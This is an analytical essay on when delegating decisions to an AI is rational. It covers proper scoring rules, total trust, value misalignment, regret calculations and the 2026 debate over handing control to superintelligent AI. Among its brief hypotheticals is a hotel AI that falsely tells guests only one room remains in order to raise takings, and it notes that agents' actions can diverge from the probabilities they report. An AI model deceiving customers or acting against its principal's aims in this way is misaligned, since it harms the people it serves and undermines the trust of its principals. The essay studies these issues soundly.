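A *proper scoring rule* measures forecast error so that a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its real probabilities. The rule is *strictly proper* if the forecaster expects any other report to score worse. The best-known proper scoring rule is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Dorst and colleagues proved that a principal totally trusts a delegate exactly when the principal expects the delegate's estimates to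 be at least as accurate as the principal's own under every strictly proper rule.

A better score on one proper scoring rule is not enough to make delegating every possible problem rational. The repair AI has an expected Brier score of 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.17, and the manager, who always says 50%, scores 0.25. Lower is better, so the AI does better than the manager, but the manager still can't trust it with an $850 repair. A proper scoring rule works like an average of losses over many decision problems, and the Brier score gives too little weight to the jobs that the AI gets wrong. A rule that put nearly all its weight on repairs costing between $800 and $900 would rank the manager higher.

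The rules must cover estimates of quantities as well as probabilities of events. Dorst and colleagues used a computer to find a three-state example in which the principal should trust the delegate's probability for every event, including conditional probabilities, but would still expect to lose by delegating. A gamble pays 29 in the first state, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The delegate accepts it in every state, expecting to gain between 0.3 and 6.9, while the principal expects to lose 0.26. Someone who tested an AI only on yes-or-no forecasts could therefore find it better at all of them, by every proper measure, and still be wrong to delegate everything to it.

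Molinari (2023), in *A global accuracy characterisation of trust*, gives a more direct proof, using scores that penalise a forecaster for accepting gambles that lose and refusing gambles that win. One step of the proof, useful in practice, shows that if trust fails for one gamble, it also fails for a range of gambles close to it, just as the repair AI does worse at every price between $800 and $900. Total trust therefore never fails on just one isolated problem, although the range may be so narrow that the principal rarely faces a problem in it.

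A forecaster can also try to serve users whose decisions it doesn't know. *U-Calibration* (2023) studies forecasts of a long series of yes-or-no events, which people with unknown payoffs use to choose actions. It measures the forecasts by their largest regret under any bounded scoring rule, where regret is how much worse they do than the best single forecast would have done if repeated for every event. The repair AI does badly by this measure. Over 1,000 jobs at $850 each, it would cost the firm about $25,000 more than leaving every machine alone, and the shortfall would keep growing in proportion to the number of jobs.

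Forecasts tuned to a single score such as Brier can't guarantee low regret for every user. Well-calibrated forecasts can, but methods that aim for calibration learn more slowly, and the underconfident repair AI shows that calibration isn't necessary. *U-Calibration* gives a method whose total regret after T forecasts grows no faster than the square root of T, so making a hundred times as many forecasts cuts the bound on regret per forecast by nine tenths. This is a promising way to build a delegate for a principal who can't list the decisions in advance. However, it covers only decisions that depend on the events forecast, and it assumes that whoever acts on the forecasts has the principal's payoffs.

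### Better information and better decisions

In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell answered a similar question about information, namely when one source is at least as useful as another for every decision, whatever the user's payoffs. Under Blackwell's theorem, source A is at least this useful compared with source B, which reports on the same facts, exactly when somebody could imitate B by scrambling A's reports at random, without looking at the facts. Suppose one repair AI marks machines correctly 80% of the time and a rival does so 70% of the time. Flipping one in six of the better AI's marks at random would reproduce the rival's performance, so no user has reason to prefer the rival.

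Many sources can't be ranked in this way. For example, one AI might flag every machine that would fail and also two fifths of the sound ones, while another might flag only machines that would fail but miss two fifths of them. If half the machines will fail, the first AI is better when repairs cost less than $500, and the second is better when they cost more. For $200 repairs, a manager who used the flags well would spend $140 per machine with the first AI and $200 with the second. For $800 repairs, the manager would spend $500 with the first and $440 with the second.

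Blackwell's theorem assumes that the user knows what each report means. The repair AI's marks are better than no information for every decision if the manager knows that "90%" really means 80%. A manager who delegates to the AI gives up the chance to make that correction, so it can be a mistake to delegate some problems to an AI even when it is worth consulting on all of them.

### When the delegate wants something else

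Herrmann and colleagues extend the theory to delegates with different values. They separate the consequences of an option from the payoffs that each party attaches to those consequences. The principal may be unsure of the delegate's values as well as its beliefs. Call any particular combination of the two the delegate's *type*, and write u for the principal's payoffs and v for the delegate's. Their theorem is that universal delegation is rational exactly when the following holds for every type and every pair of options a and b:

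if E[u(a) | type] > E[u(b) | type], then D(v(a)) > D(v(b)).

Delegating every possible problem is rational only if the delegate strictly prefers a to b whenever the principal would strictly prefer a to b after learning the delegate's type. So if the delegate thinks one event is more likely than another, a principal who knew its type would think the first at least as likely as the second. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment.

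The theorem depends on four conditions:

- *Clarity*: the delegate is certain of its own beliefs and values.
- *Richness*: for any two options and any event, there is a third option that has the results of one if the event happens and of the other if it doesn't.
- *Stochastic choice*: a delegate that is indifferent between two options will sometimes pick each of them.
- *Constant acts*: there are two consequences, one of which the principal strictly prefers, and for each there is an option that leads to it in every state.

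The theorem is so strict because richness allows options to be spliced together. Suppose a delegate of some type picks b, although the principal would prefer a if they knew that the delegate was of this type. We can then construct an option a* that has the results of a if the delegate is of this type and some fixed result otherwise, and an option b* that combines b with the same fixed result in the same way. A delegate of this type is certain of its type, so it treats the choice between a* and b* as a choice between a and b, and picks b*. If the delegate is of any other type, a* and b* give the same result. The principal would therefore do better to take a* without delegating. The ticket that was void unless Alice said "75%" is a spliced option of this kind.

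Stochastic choice deals with a delegate that is indifferent between a and b but always happens to pick the one the principal prefers. However, the theorem as printed also needs to assume that the delegate breaks ties independently of the facts. Suppose both parties think a coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, and both want to win a bet on it. They agree about every option, but the delegate, being indifferent, might happen to bet on tails whenever the coin will land heads and on heads whenever it will land tails, and so lose every time.

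Herrmann and colleagues write out only the argument from universal delegation to agreement. With the added assumption, the converse has a short proof. A delegate that meets the condition never picks an option when the principal, knowing the delegate's type, would strictly prefer another. So for each type, delegating is at least as good as any fixed option, and it is therefore at least as good on average.

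When the range of possible problems is narrower, the principal can tolerate much more disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues imagine a principal who thinks rain is 50% likely and will face a single bet on it. The bet costs x dollars and pays one dollar if it rains, but the principal doesn't yet know x. A delegate with the same values will put the chance of rain at either 60% or 40%. The principal thinks the delegate is so underconfident that a forecast of 60% would make the principal certain of rain, and a forecast of 40% certain of a dry day. At every price, delegating is at least as good as the principal choosing without the forecast. But at 90 cents the delegate refuses the bet even when its forecast is 60%, while the principal would accept the bet on hearing that forecast.

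Differences in values can be harmless in the same way. Suppose training has led the underconfident repair AI, which gives breakdown chances of 70% and 30%, to treat a $1,000 breakdown as if it cost $1,100. It will repair the "70%" machines for up to $770 and the "30%" machines for up to $330. Both limits fall inside the ranges in which the AI does at least as well as the manager at every price ($500 to $800 and $200 to $500), so the firm can delegate all its repair decisions. For the "70%" machines, the AI's errors about chances and costs partly cancel. If it treated a breakdown as costing $1,300, it would pay up to $910 to repair a "70%" machine, and the firm would lose on every job priced between $800 and $910.

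### Limits of the theorems

The proofs cover models with a finite number of states. This restriction probably matters little in practice, because a fine grid of states can approximate a continuous quantity like temperature.

The assumption that the delegate has definite beliefs and values matters more. If a language model's valuation of an option changes with the option's position in the menu, there is no single estimate D(X) for the principal to trust. The principal would need to trust the model under every way of presenting a problem.

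Total trust is also a relation between two sets of beliefs, and the principal's may be wrong. A gullible investor can totally trust a fraudulent stock tipster, and it is then rational, by the investor's own probabilities, to let the tipster make every decision. The theorems show what a principal must believe for it to be rational to delegate everything, but not whether the principal has good evidence for those beliefs.

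### The dispute over handing decisions to superintelligent AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should give decisions to *superintelligent* AI, which would be far more intelligent than any human. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. On this view, once an AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control is irrational or even unethical. Supporters point to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive much less if the cars prove safer than human drivers.

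Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a cure for cancer in exchange for all human control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

The example of self-driving cars does not justify handing society over to an AI. Crash records can show that an AI drives better on average, but driving is a fairly narrow range of problems with a result that everyone can measure. The records are not evidence of how the AI would settle a tax dispute or a border conflict. Extending the argument to every decision would require something like total trust in the AI and agreement between its values and people's, which no record of success at particular tasks could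 establish.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. As Mills notes, he has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes his reply to an Axios report. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will, and said that the report had confused AI governing society with AI completing a particular task from start to finish. He gave driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software as examples of such tasks, and said that more automation could bring economic gains and sometimes save lives. Axios stood by its report.

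Amodei's distinction resembles the one between local and universal delegation. A principal can delegate a task to an AI with somewhat different aims if the differences don't affect the choices the task involves. Governing a society raises such a wide range of problems that few differences would be harmless.

His own objection to government by AI is different. In the post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the argument against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". He argued that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions. The theorems can't represent this objection, because in them a payoff depends only on the option and the facts, not on who chose. People who value governing themselves could reasonably refuse a delegate they totally trusted.

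The theorems also assume a single principal, while a society has many. If two citizens would still disagree about a policy after learning everything about the AI's beliefs and values, the AI can't agree with both. Under the conditions of Herrmann and colleagues' theorem, it would then be irrational for at least one of them to delegate every possible problem to the AI, however capable it was.

The limits of a task are also hard to define. Amodei accepts that writing software is a task, but he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude, Anthropic's AI, to build successive frontier models fully autonomously, even though much of that work is writing software. According to the Straits Times, he did not say where the line should be. An AI that designs its successors influences how they will decide problems that nobody has yet thought of, so permission for that one task could amount to delegating a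 very wide range of decisions.

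## How is expected performance over many possible problems calculated?

The repair AI is overconfident, which makes it a worse judge than the manager on some jobs. Whether that matters to the firm depends on how many such jobs arrive. To find out, the manager has to calculate the loss from each way of deciding on each kind of job, then weight each loss by how often the firm expects that kind of job.

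### Regret over a range of gambles

Herrmann and colleagues set up this calculation for problems with two options, accepting a gamble or rejecting it. A gamble g pays g(ω) in state ω, and rejecting it always pays nothing. A repair job has this form if the manager measures payoffs relative to leaving the machine alone. Repairing a machine that would have failed costs c and saves 1, so it gains 1 − c, and repairing a sound machine loses c.

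Somebody who knew the state would accept every gamble that pays zero or more in it and reject the rest. A way of deciding, D, can go wrong by accepting a gamble that loses or by rejecting one that would have won. In both cases the regret is the size of the payoff, |g(ω)|. The expected regret is therefore

L(D) = Σ π(ω) × ∫ |g(ω)| dμ(g),

where the sum covers all the states and the integral covers the gambles that D gets wrong in state ω. The integral is an average over the problem distribution μ. If only a few problems can arise, it means multiplying the regret in each by the probability of that problem and adding up the results.

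The set of gambles the delegate accepts has to vary from state to state because its beliefs do, although Herrmann and colleagues write D in the formula as if it were a single set. The formula also uses the same μ in every state, which assumes that the problem that arises is no evidence about the facts. If the most expensive repairs tended to be on the worst machines, the manager would need one distribution of prices for machines that will fail and another for sound ones.

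The formula adapts a measure from Konek's *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (2023), which deals with forecasters who don't commit to a single probability. Such a forecaster may refuse a bet on rain and also refuse the opposite bet, so Konek scores the set of all gambles the forecaster would accept. Accepting a bigger loss must count as a bigger error, and so must passing up a bigger win. Konek adds three requirements: doubling a gamble doubles the error, only the payoff in the actual state matters, and all states get the same treatment. The penalty then has to be proportional to |g(ω)|, and anyone with definite probabilities expects their own set of gambles to score better than any other. Konek uses μ as a fixed measure of the size of a set of errors, but Herrmann and colleagues use it as the principal's forecast of which problems will arise.

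Their rule is to delegate when the AI's expected regret is no greater than the principal's. This is the same as choosing whoever has the higher expected payoff. With full knowledge, a person facing gamble g would get g(ω) or zero, whichever is larger, and regret is the difference between that and what D earns. Averaging over all states and problems gives

expected regret = expected payoff with full knowledge − expected payoff of D.

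The first term on the right doesn't depend on who decides, so whoever has the lower regret also has the higher payoff. (This holds only if the AI and the principal would face the same distribution of problems. Otherwise the first term differs between them.)

The argument works for any number of options, and the hotel example confirms it. If room prices and refunds are equally common, full knowledge would earn $85 per decision on average, while the AI earns $65 and the manager earns $55. The AI's regret is $20 and the manager's is $30, so the AI is ahead by $10 whether we compare payoffs or regrets. Regret also shows how much room there is for improvement, which a payoff alone does not. The AI's regret of $20 means that no delegate could average more than $20 per decision above the AI on these problems.

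### The repair firm's figures

When the repair cost c is below 0.5, the manager repairs every machine. Half of these repairs are unnecessary and waste c each, so the expected regret is c/2. When c is above 0.5, the manager repairs nothing. Half the machines then break down, and repairing each of those would have saved 1 − c, so the expected regret is (1 − c)/2. For any c, the manager's expected regret is therefore half the smaller of c and 1 − c.

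When c is between 0.1 and 0.9, the AI repairs the machines it marks "90%" and leaves those it marks "10%". A fifth of the first group were sound, and a fifth of the second group fail. Its expected regret is

0.5 × 0.2 × c + 0.5 × 0.2 × (1 − c) = 0.1,

whatever the price. Below 0.1 the AI repairs everything and above 0.9 it repairs nothing, exactly as the manager does, so the two have the same regret there.

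| Repair cost c | Manager's regret | AI's regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.15 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 0.85 | 0.075 | 0.1 |

Suppose first that c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager's average regret is 0.125. The AI's regret is 0.1 on four fifths of the jobs, which contributes 0.08 to its average, and the two ends of the range add 0.0025 each, for a total of 0.085. This is lower than the manager's average, so the firm should delegate. If a breakdown costs $1,000, the AI saves $40 per job on average.

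Now suppose that every job costs between 0.1 and 0.2, because the firm services only one kind of pump. The AI's average regret is 0.1 and the manager's is 0.075, so delegating would cost the firm $25 per job. The AI is as accurate as before, and only the distribution of problems has changed.

Most firms would be somewhere in between. If the repair firm added extra pump jobs to its evenly spread ones, delegation would remain worthwhile until the pump jobs made up about 62% of the total.

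Two AIs with the same average regret can do badly at different prices. The underconfident AI that marks its machines "70%" and "30%" also has an average regret of 0.085 when prices are evenly spread, yet it never does worse than the manager. The overconfident AI does worse than the underconfident one at prices between 0.1 and 0.2 and between 0.8 and 0.9, and makes up the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 and between 0.7 and 0.8. A manager who is confident that prices are evenly spread has no reason to prefer either AI, but one who is unsure about the prices should prefer the underconfident AI.

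### How much misalignment can accuracy offset?

The same calculation can show how much misalignment is tolerable. Suppose training has biased the overconfident AI toward repairs, so that it treats each one as 0.2 cheaper than it is. It then repairs the "90%" machines at any price, and the "10%" machines whenever c is below 0.3. When c is below 0.3, it therefore repairs every machine, which contributes 0.0225 to the average regret. On the remaining 70% of jobs, its regret is still 0.1, which contributes 0.07. The total is 0.0925, so the firm still saves $32.50 per job compared with leaving the decisions to the manager.

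Larger biases increase the average regret. It is 0.1125 at a bias of 0.4, and at a bias of about 0.47 it equals the manager's 0.125, so delegation no longer reduces regret. An AI with a bias of 0.9 repairs every machine at every price and has twice the manager's average regret.

The tolerable bias depends on accuracy. For AIs whose probabilities are calibrated, it is as follows, again with prices spread evenly between 0 and 1:

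| Share of machines the AI marks correctly | Largest bias at which delegation pays |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 |
| 80% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.71 |

Even an AI that always correctly identifies which machines would fail isn't worth using if its bias is above 0.71, because it would spend too much on sound machines.

The calibrated AI that marks 80% of machines correctly tolerates less bias than the overconfident one with the same accuracy, 0.37 against 0.47. The overconfident AI gives the safer machines a probability of 10% instead of 20%, so it is less willing to repair them, which partly offsets its bias toward repairs. With a bias of 0.2, correcting its probabilities would raise its average regret from 0.0925 to 0.1. Improving a misaligned AI's forecasts without changing its aims can therefore make it a worse delegate. This depends on the two faults having opposite effects, as they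 do on the safer machines here. An underconfident AI with the same bias would benefit from better calibration.

### Scoring rules as averages over decisions

The calculation is simpler if the delegate shares the principal's aims and acts on its own probabilities. In each repair job, all that matters about the AI's forecast is whether it puts the chance of failure above or below c. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein 2017) shows how to reduce any choice between two options that depends on a single event to a threshold of this kind and a measure of the stakes. In the umbrella problem, carrying the umbrella on a dry day has a regret of 3, and getting wet has a regret of 7. The stakes are the sum of the two, 10, and the threshold is 3/10, so the person should take the umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 30%.

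Somebody who doesn't know which decisions will depend on a forecast can average over the thresholds. Let m(q) be the weight on threshold q, which Levinstein defines as the probability density of meeting that threshold multiplied by the stakes expected there. A forecast of x then has an average loss of

∫ (1 − q) m(q) dq, for q from x to 1, if the event happens, and

∫ q m(q) dq, for q from 0 to x, if it doesn't.

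The first integral covers the thresholds above the forecast, where the person did nothing and the event happened. The second covers the thresholds below it, where the person acted and the event didn't happen.

Schervish (1989) proved in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* that losses calculated in this way always form a proper scoring rule. He also proved that, with some technical exceptions, every proper scoring rule is an average of this kind for some choice of weights. Each rule is therefore the right measure for somebody who expects a particular mixture of decisions. If the weights are positive at practically every threshold, the rule is strictly proper. If some range of thresholds has no weight, all forecasts within that range get the same score, because no decision depends on the difference between them.

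With equal weights, m(q) = 1, the two integrals are (1 − x)²/2 and x²/2. These are half the Brier score, so when prices are evenly spread, the repair AI's average regret is 0.085, half its Brier score of 0.17, and the manager's is 0.125, half of 0.25.

The *log score* is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Its weights are

m(q) = 1 / (q × (1 − q)),

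so a threshold of 1% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. It suits somebody whose decisions often turn on very small or very large probabilities and who has a lot at stake in them. The *spherical score* gives more weight to the middle, where a threshold of 50% counts nearly three times as much as one close to 0 or 100%. If p is the probability given to what happened, the spherical score is 1 − p/√(p² + (1 − p)²).

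Konek calculates expected performance for gambles whose payoffs in three states are drawn independently from the same bell curve, centred on zero. With two states, the same calculation gives a multiple of the spherical score. A principal who expects gambles like these should therefore use the spherical score to compare forecasters.

The choice of score can change the conclusion. Suppose another repair AI sorts the machines just as well as the first, but marks them "99%" and "1%".

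| Expected score (lower is better) | Manager, always 50% | AI saying 90% or 10% | AI saying 99% or 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the Brier score | 0.125 | 0.085 | 0.098 |
| Log score | 0.693 | 0.545 | 0.929 |
| Spherical score | 0.293 | 0.183 | 0.198 |

The very overconfident AI does better than the manager by the Brier and spherical scores but worse by the log score, which gives a lot of weight to cheap repairs. Suppose a repair costs $20 and a breakdown costs $1,000. If the AI has marked a machine "1%", it turns down the repair, while the manager would accept it. But a fifth of the machines the AI marks "1%" fail, so leaving one alone costs $200 on average.

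None of the standard scores is likely to match a real principal's decisions exactly. Levinstein gives the example of a homeowner considering fire insurance. The difference between a 1% and a 0.01% chance of fire affects how much insurance is worth buying, so the weights should be high near zero, as in the log score. But the difference between one in a million and one in ten million affects none of the homeowner's decisions, and the log score's weights keep growing all the way to zero. As a result, a forecaster who gives a probability of zero to something that happens gets an infinitely bad log score, however good the rest of their record is, a penalty that few principals' decisions would justify.

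A principal can also design a score by choosing the weights on the thresholds and working out both penalties from them. The two penalties can't be set separately. *A Simple Integral Representation of Single-Event Scoring Rules* (Pruss, 2026) gives a formula that derives the score for cases where the event doesn't happen from the score for cases where it does. Apart from an added constant and the treatment of forecasts of exactly 100%, only one such score keeps the rule proper. A firm that raised the penalty for missed breakdowns but left the penalty for false alarms alone would therefore reward forecasters for reporting something other than their real probabilities.

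### Good forecasts and bad decisions

A score measures a delegate's decisions only if the delegate acts on its forecasts in the way the score assumes. The repair AI's bias affects what it does with its probabilities, not the probabilities themselves, so its Brier score is 0.17 whether its bias is 0, 0.2 or 0.9. Its average regret rises from 0.085 to 0.25 over the same range, and no test of forecasting would detect that increase.

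The problem can arise without any misalignment. *Threshold Choice Methods* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2018) points out that the expected loss from using a model depends on both the distribution of costs and the rule that turns the model's scores into decisions. The paper compares two models on the same data, with every cost ratio equally likely, under three rules: a fixed threshold of 0.5, a threshold equal to the cost ratio, and a threshold set so that the share of cases classed as positive equals the cost ratio.

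| Rule | Expected loss, model A | Expected loss, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Threshold equal to the cost ratio | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| Share of positives equal to the cost ratio | 0.188 | 0.248 |

Model B is better under the first two rules, but model A with the third rule is the best of the six combinations. A's scores rank the cases well but are inaccurate as probabilities, so A performs better with a rule that uses only the ranking.

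The repair AI would also do worse with a fixed threshold. If it repaired every machine marked "90%" and no others, regardless of price, its regret would be 0.1 on every job instead of 0.085 on average. That is still lower than the manager's 0.125 when prices are evenly spread, but a firm that had calculated the AI's performance from its Brier score would have overestimated it.

This is a practical concern with language models, because the actions a model takes as an agent may be inconsistent with the probabilities it reports when asked. It is safer to use the delegate's actual choices in the regret formula. Scoring rules can still help show whether a delegate performs badly because it forecasts badly or because it pursues a different goal.

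### Scores for a limited range of thresholds

A uniform average includes many decisions that a principal will never face. In medicine, this has led to a dispute about the Brier score. Assel and colleagues argued in 2017 that the score gives weight to thresholds no doctor would use, and so can rank diagnostic tests in the wrong order. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, accept this point but keep the score, averaging only over the relevant range of thresholds.

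Their cost model is the same as the repair firm's. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between a and b, the average regret can be worked out from two Brier scores. First, *clip* each forecast to the range, so that anything below a becomes a and anything above b becomes b. Then do the same to the outcomes, which are 0 or 1. The average regret is

[Brier score of the clipped forecasts − Brier score of the clipped outcomes] / (2 × (b − a)).

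For pump jobs priced between 0.1 and 0.2, the AI's "90%" becomes 0.2 and its "10%" stays at 0.1. The clipped forecasts have a Brier score of 0.345, and the clipped outcomes have a score of 0.325. Dividing the difference of 0.02 by 0.2 gives 0.1. The manager's 50% becomes 0.2, which has a Brier score of 0.34, and the same calculation gives 0.075. Both results match those found by calculating directly.

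Flores and colleagues omit the 2 in the denominator when they state the formula, although their proof gives twice the average regret. They also omit it from their statement about the ordinary Brier score. The error doesn't change which model ranks higher, but it doubles every amount. With evenly spread prices, a firm that used the printed formula would think the AI saves $80 per job when it saves $40, and might pay $60 per job for it.

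Flores and colleagues repeated the comparison by Assel and colleagues with a million simulated patients. Among eight tests and simple policies, a highly specific test, which rarely raises false alarms, had the best ordinary Brier score, at 0.14. A highly sensitive test, which rarely misses a case, had the second worst, at 0.41. When Flores and colleagues counted only thresholds between 5% and 20%, the sensitive test ranked first. This second ranking is the relevant one for doctors with thresholds in that range, who would rather treat several healthy patients than miss one who is ill.

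Flores and colleagues found a similar reversal with real data on breast cancer. Doctors may offer the drug tamoxifen to a woman whose risk of the disease is above some threshold, but they disagree about what the threshold should be. An older standard is 1.66%, and a US government task force recommends 3%. One of the four models in the study was a version of XGBoost, a widely used machine-learning method, adjusted to work well around 2%. Its ordinary Brier score was much worse than the other three models' (0.0415 against 0.0263). But for thresholds between 1.66% and 3%, it performed best, with about 18% less regret than the others. The ranking held when the researchers moved the ends of the range moderately.

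A principal often needs to compare using the AI with having no delegate at all. Flores and colleagues describe a *skill score* for this, which is 1 for perfect decisions and 0 for somebody who, like the repair manager, knows only how common the event is. With evenly spread prices, the AI's skill score is 1 − 0.085/0.125 = 0.32, so it removes about a third of the avoidable loss. For the pump jobs the score is −0.33, so the AI adds to the loss.

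### What accuracy and ranking measures leave out

Researchers seldom report figures from which a principal could calculate expected performance over many possible problems. Flores and colleagues used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Among papers that tested a system for sorting cases into two classes, 55.8% at ICML (general machine learning) and 61.3% at FAccT (fairness and accountability) reported accuracy, the share of cases the system got right. At CHIL (health), 78.8% reported AUC, which measures how well the system ranks cases. Fewer than 15% of papers used a proper scoring rule. The researchers checked only a handful of the model's readings by hand, but the differences are too large for occasional misreadings to explain.

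Accuracy reflects regret at a single threshold, c = 0.5, where both kinds of error are equally bad and regret is half the error rate. The repair AI's accuracy of 80% therefore corresponds to a regret of 0.1. The AI's advantage over the manager is largest at this threshold. A firm that looked only at accuracy would compare the AI's 80% with the manager's 50% and hand over the pump jobs too.

AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a randomly chosive positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. The repair AI's AUC is 0.8. It would still be 0.8 if the AI marked the same machines "3%" and "2%", because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. But an AI that acted on those figures would leave nearly every machine alone, and its average regret would be about 0.24, almost twice the manager's.

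Flores and colleagues still recommend AUC where there is a limit on how many cases anyone can act on and the limit varies. If the firm's crew could repair only so many machines a day, the AI's job would be to put the machines most likely to fail at the top of the list, and only the order would matter. But AUC is poor evidence of how well an AI would do if it had authority to approve any repair it thought worthwhile.

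### The noisy expert

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate the method with a principal, Alice, who can open a box or leave it shut. Opening it yields −5, 3 or 8 with equal probability, and leaving it shut yields 0. Opening the box yields 2 on average, so Alice always opens it if she decides for herself.

Her possible delegate, Bob, first looks into another box, which shows him one value that Alice's box doesn't hold. But his payoff from opening differs from hers by a constant, which is equally likely to be +4 or −3. Alice doesn't know which. Bob opens the box if he expects a positive payoff for himself:

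| Values Bob thinks possible | Average for Alice | Bob's choice with +4 | Bob's choice with −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 or 3 | −1 | Open | Leave shut |
| −5 or 8 | 1.5 | Open | Leave shut |
| 3 or 8 | 5.5 | Open | Open |

There are twelve equally likely cases, since the box can hold three values, Bob can see either of the other two, and his constant can take two values. When the constant is +4, Bob always opens the box, and in two cases he finds −5. When it is −3, he avoids −5 both times, but he leaves a box containing 3 shut in one case and one containing 8 in another. His expected regret is (5 + 5 + 3 + 8)/12 = 21/12. Alice opens a box containing −5 in four of the twelve cases, so her expected regret is 20/12. Someone who always knew what the box held would earn 44/12 on average, so the expected payoffs are 23/12 for Bob and 24/12 for Alice. Alice should therefore decide for herself, though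 her advantage is only 1/12.

Herrmann and colleagues reach the same conclusion but make an arithmetic mistake. They score each party by subtracting gains from losses, so a lower score is better, and they give Bob's gain as 32/12. Their own list of the twelve cases gives 33/12, because they define a gain as a winning gamble that the decision-maker accepts, and Bob opens a 3 three times and an 8 three times. If the two losses he avoids also counted as gains, as in their appendix, the total would be 43/12.

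The printed scores also overstate Alice's lead. They are −11/12 for Bob and −24/12 for Alice, a difference of 13/12, but her expected payoff is only 1/12 higher. Correcting the gain to 33/12 still leaves a difference of 1, because a winning box that Bob leaves shut is counted against him twice, once as a loss and once as a prize missing from his gains. Alice never leaves a winning box shut, so the double counting doesn't affect her score.

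The example contains only one decision problem, so it averages over the facts and over Bob's possible aims but not over different problems. It still shows how the benefit of Bob's information compares with the harm from his misalignment. If Bob wanted exactly what Alice wants, he would leave the box shut only when it might hold −5 or 3, and the expected payoff would be 28/12. His information therefore raises Alice's expected payoff by 4/12, and his misalignment lowers it by 5/12. If the lower constant were −1 instead of −3, a Bob with that constant would make the same choices as one who shared her aims. The expected payoff over both constants would rise to 26/12, and Alice should then let Bob decide.

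## What if the AI meets different problems from the principal?

When Alice considered letting Bob decide for her, both faced the same box. But an AI often meets problems that its principal would never have met. In those cases, comparing how well the two handle a given set of problems is not enough.

The problems differ because the AI can act in more situations than the principal does. A hotel manager who sets room prices once a day never has to decide what to charge at 3 a.m., just after an airline has cancelled a flight, but an AI that reviews the prices every minute does. Some problems exist only because the delegate is an AI. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), a marketplace run by AI agents, one person told their agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5, and the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

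Reach can also add options to a problem the principal already has. A delegate that shares the principal's aims and beliefs will ignore any option the principal would reject, so the extra options do no harm. A misaligned delegate may choose one that harms the principal. Suppose the hotel's AI can tell guests, falsely, that only one room remains. If it aims only to maximize tonight's takings, it will send this message, which brings in an extra $10 tonight but loses the hotel $30 of later business.

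Herrmann and colleagues use two problem distributions, μ_self for the problems the principal would face and μ_delegate for those the AI would face. The principal should delegate if the AI's expected payoff over μ_delegate is at least as high as the principal's own over μ_self. This condition can fail even if the principal trusts the AI completely and shares its values. For example, a firm might rightly trust an AI to conduct any negotiation, but still lose by delegating if the AI's speed drew the firm into much riskier negotiations.

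### Five boxes

Herrmann and colleagues isolate the effect of reach with an example in which Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and aims. Each box is equally likely to hold any of the listed amounts. Whoever decides can open the box and take what it holds, or leave it shut and get nothing.

| Box | Possible contents | Average contents | Choice | Expected payoff | Within reach of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
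| 1 | −6, 3, 9 | 2 | Open | 2 | Both |
| 2 | −8, −4, 12 | 0 | Open (a tie) | 0 | Both |
| 3 | −10, 2, 3 | −1.67 | Leave shut | 0 | Both |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.5 | Open | 2.5 | Bob only |
| 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Open | 5 | Bob only |

If each meets one box at random from those within reach, Alice's expected payoff is 2/3 ≈ 0.67 and Bob's is 9.5/5 = 1.9. Alice should delegate, even though Bob would treat each of her boxes exactly as she does. His entire advantage of 1.23 comes from the last two boxes.

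Herrmann and colleagues point out that a delegate who tried to minimise Alice's payoff could still be worth having if he had enough reach that his worst option was better for her than the best of her own. That can't happen with these boxes, because a hostile Bob could leave them all shut. It would take a problem in which every option was good for Alice, such as a choice between two jobs that both pay more than any she could find herself.

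### Average or total?

The averages of 0.67 and 1.9 assume that one box arrives at random. If Alice and Bob could each work through every box within reach, Alice would get a total of 2 and Bob 9.5. If each could pick a single box, Alice would get 2 and Bob 5. Bob is ahead in all three cases, so the example doesn't show how much the way problems arrive can matter.

Suppose instead that a delegate can reach Alice's three boxes and one more, which always holds 0.1. The average falls from 0.67 to 2.1/4 = 0.525, but the total rises from 2 to 2.1. Alice should refuse this delegate if only one box will arrive, because the new box might take the place of a better one, but she should accept if the delegate can open all four.

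A faster AI usually handles more problems, so the right figure is often the total payoff, which is the average payoff multiplied by the expected number of problems. The AI only has to handle the additional problems better than if they were left alone, even if the principal would have handled them better, provided that the extra work doesn't use up time or money that more valuable work needs. Losses also grow with the number of problems. An AI that loses a dollar per decision loses $10 over ten decisions and $1,000 over a thousand.

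### Why the net score can mislead

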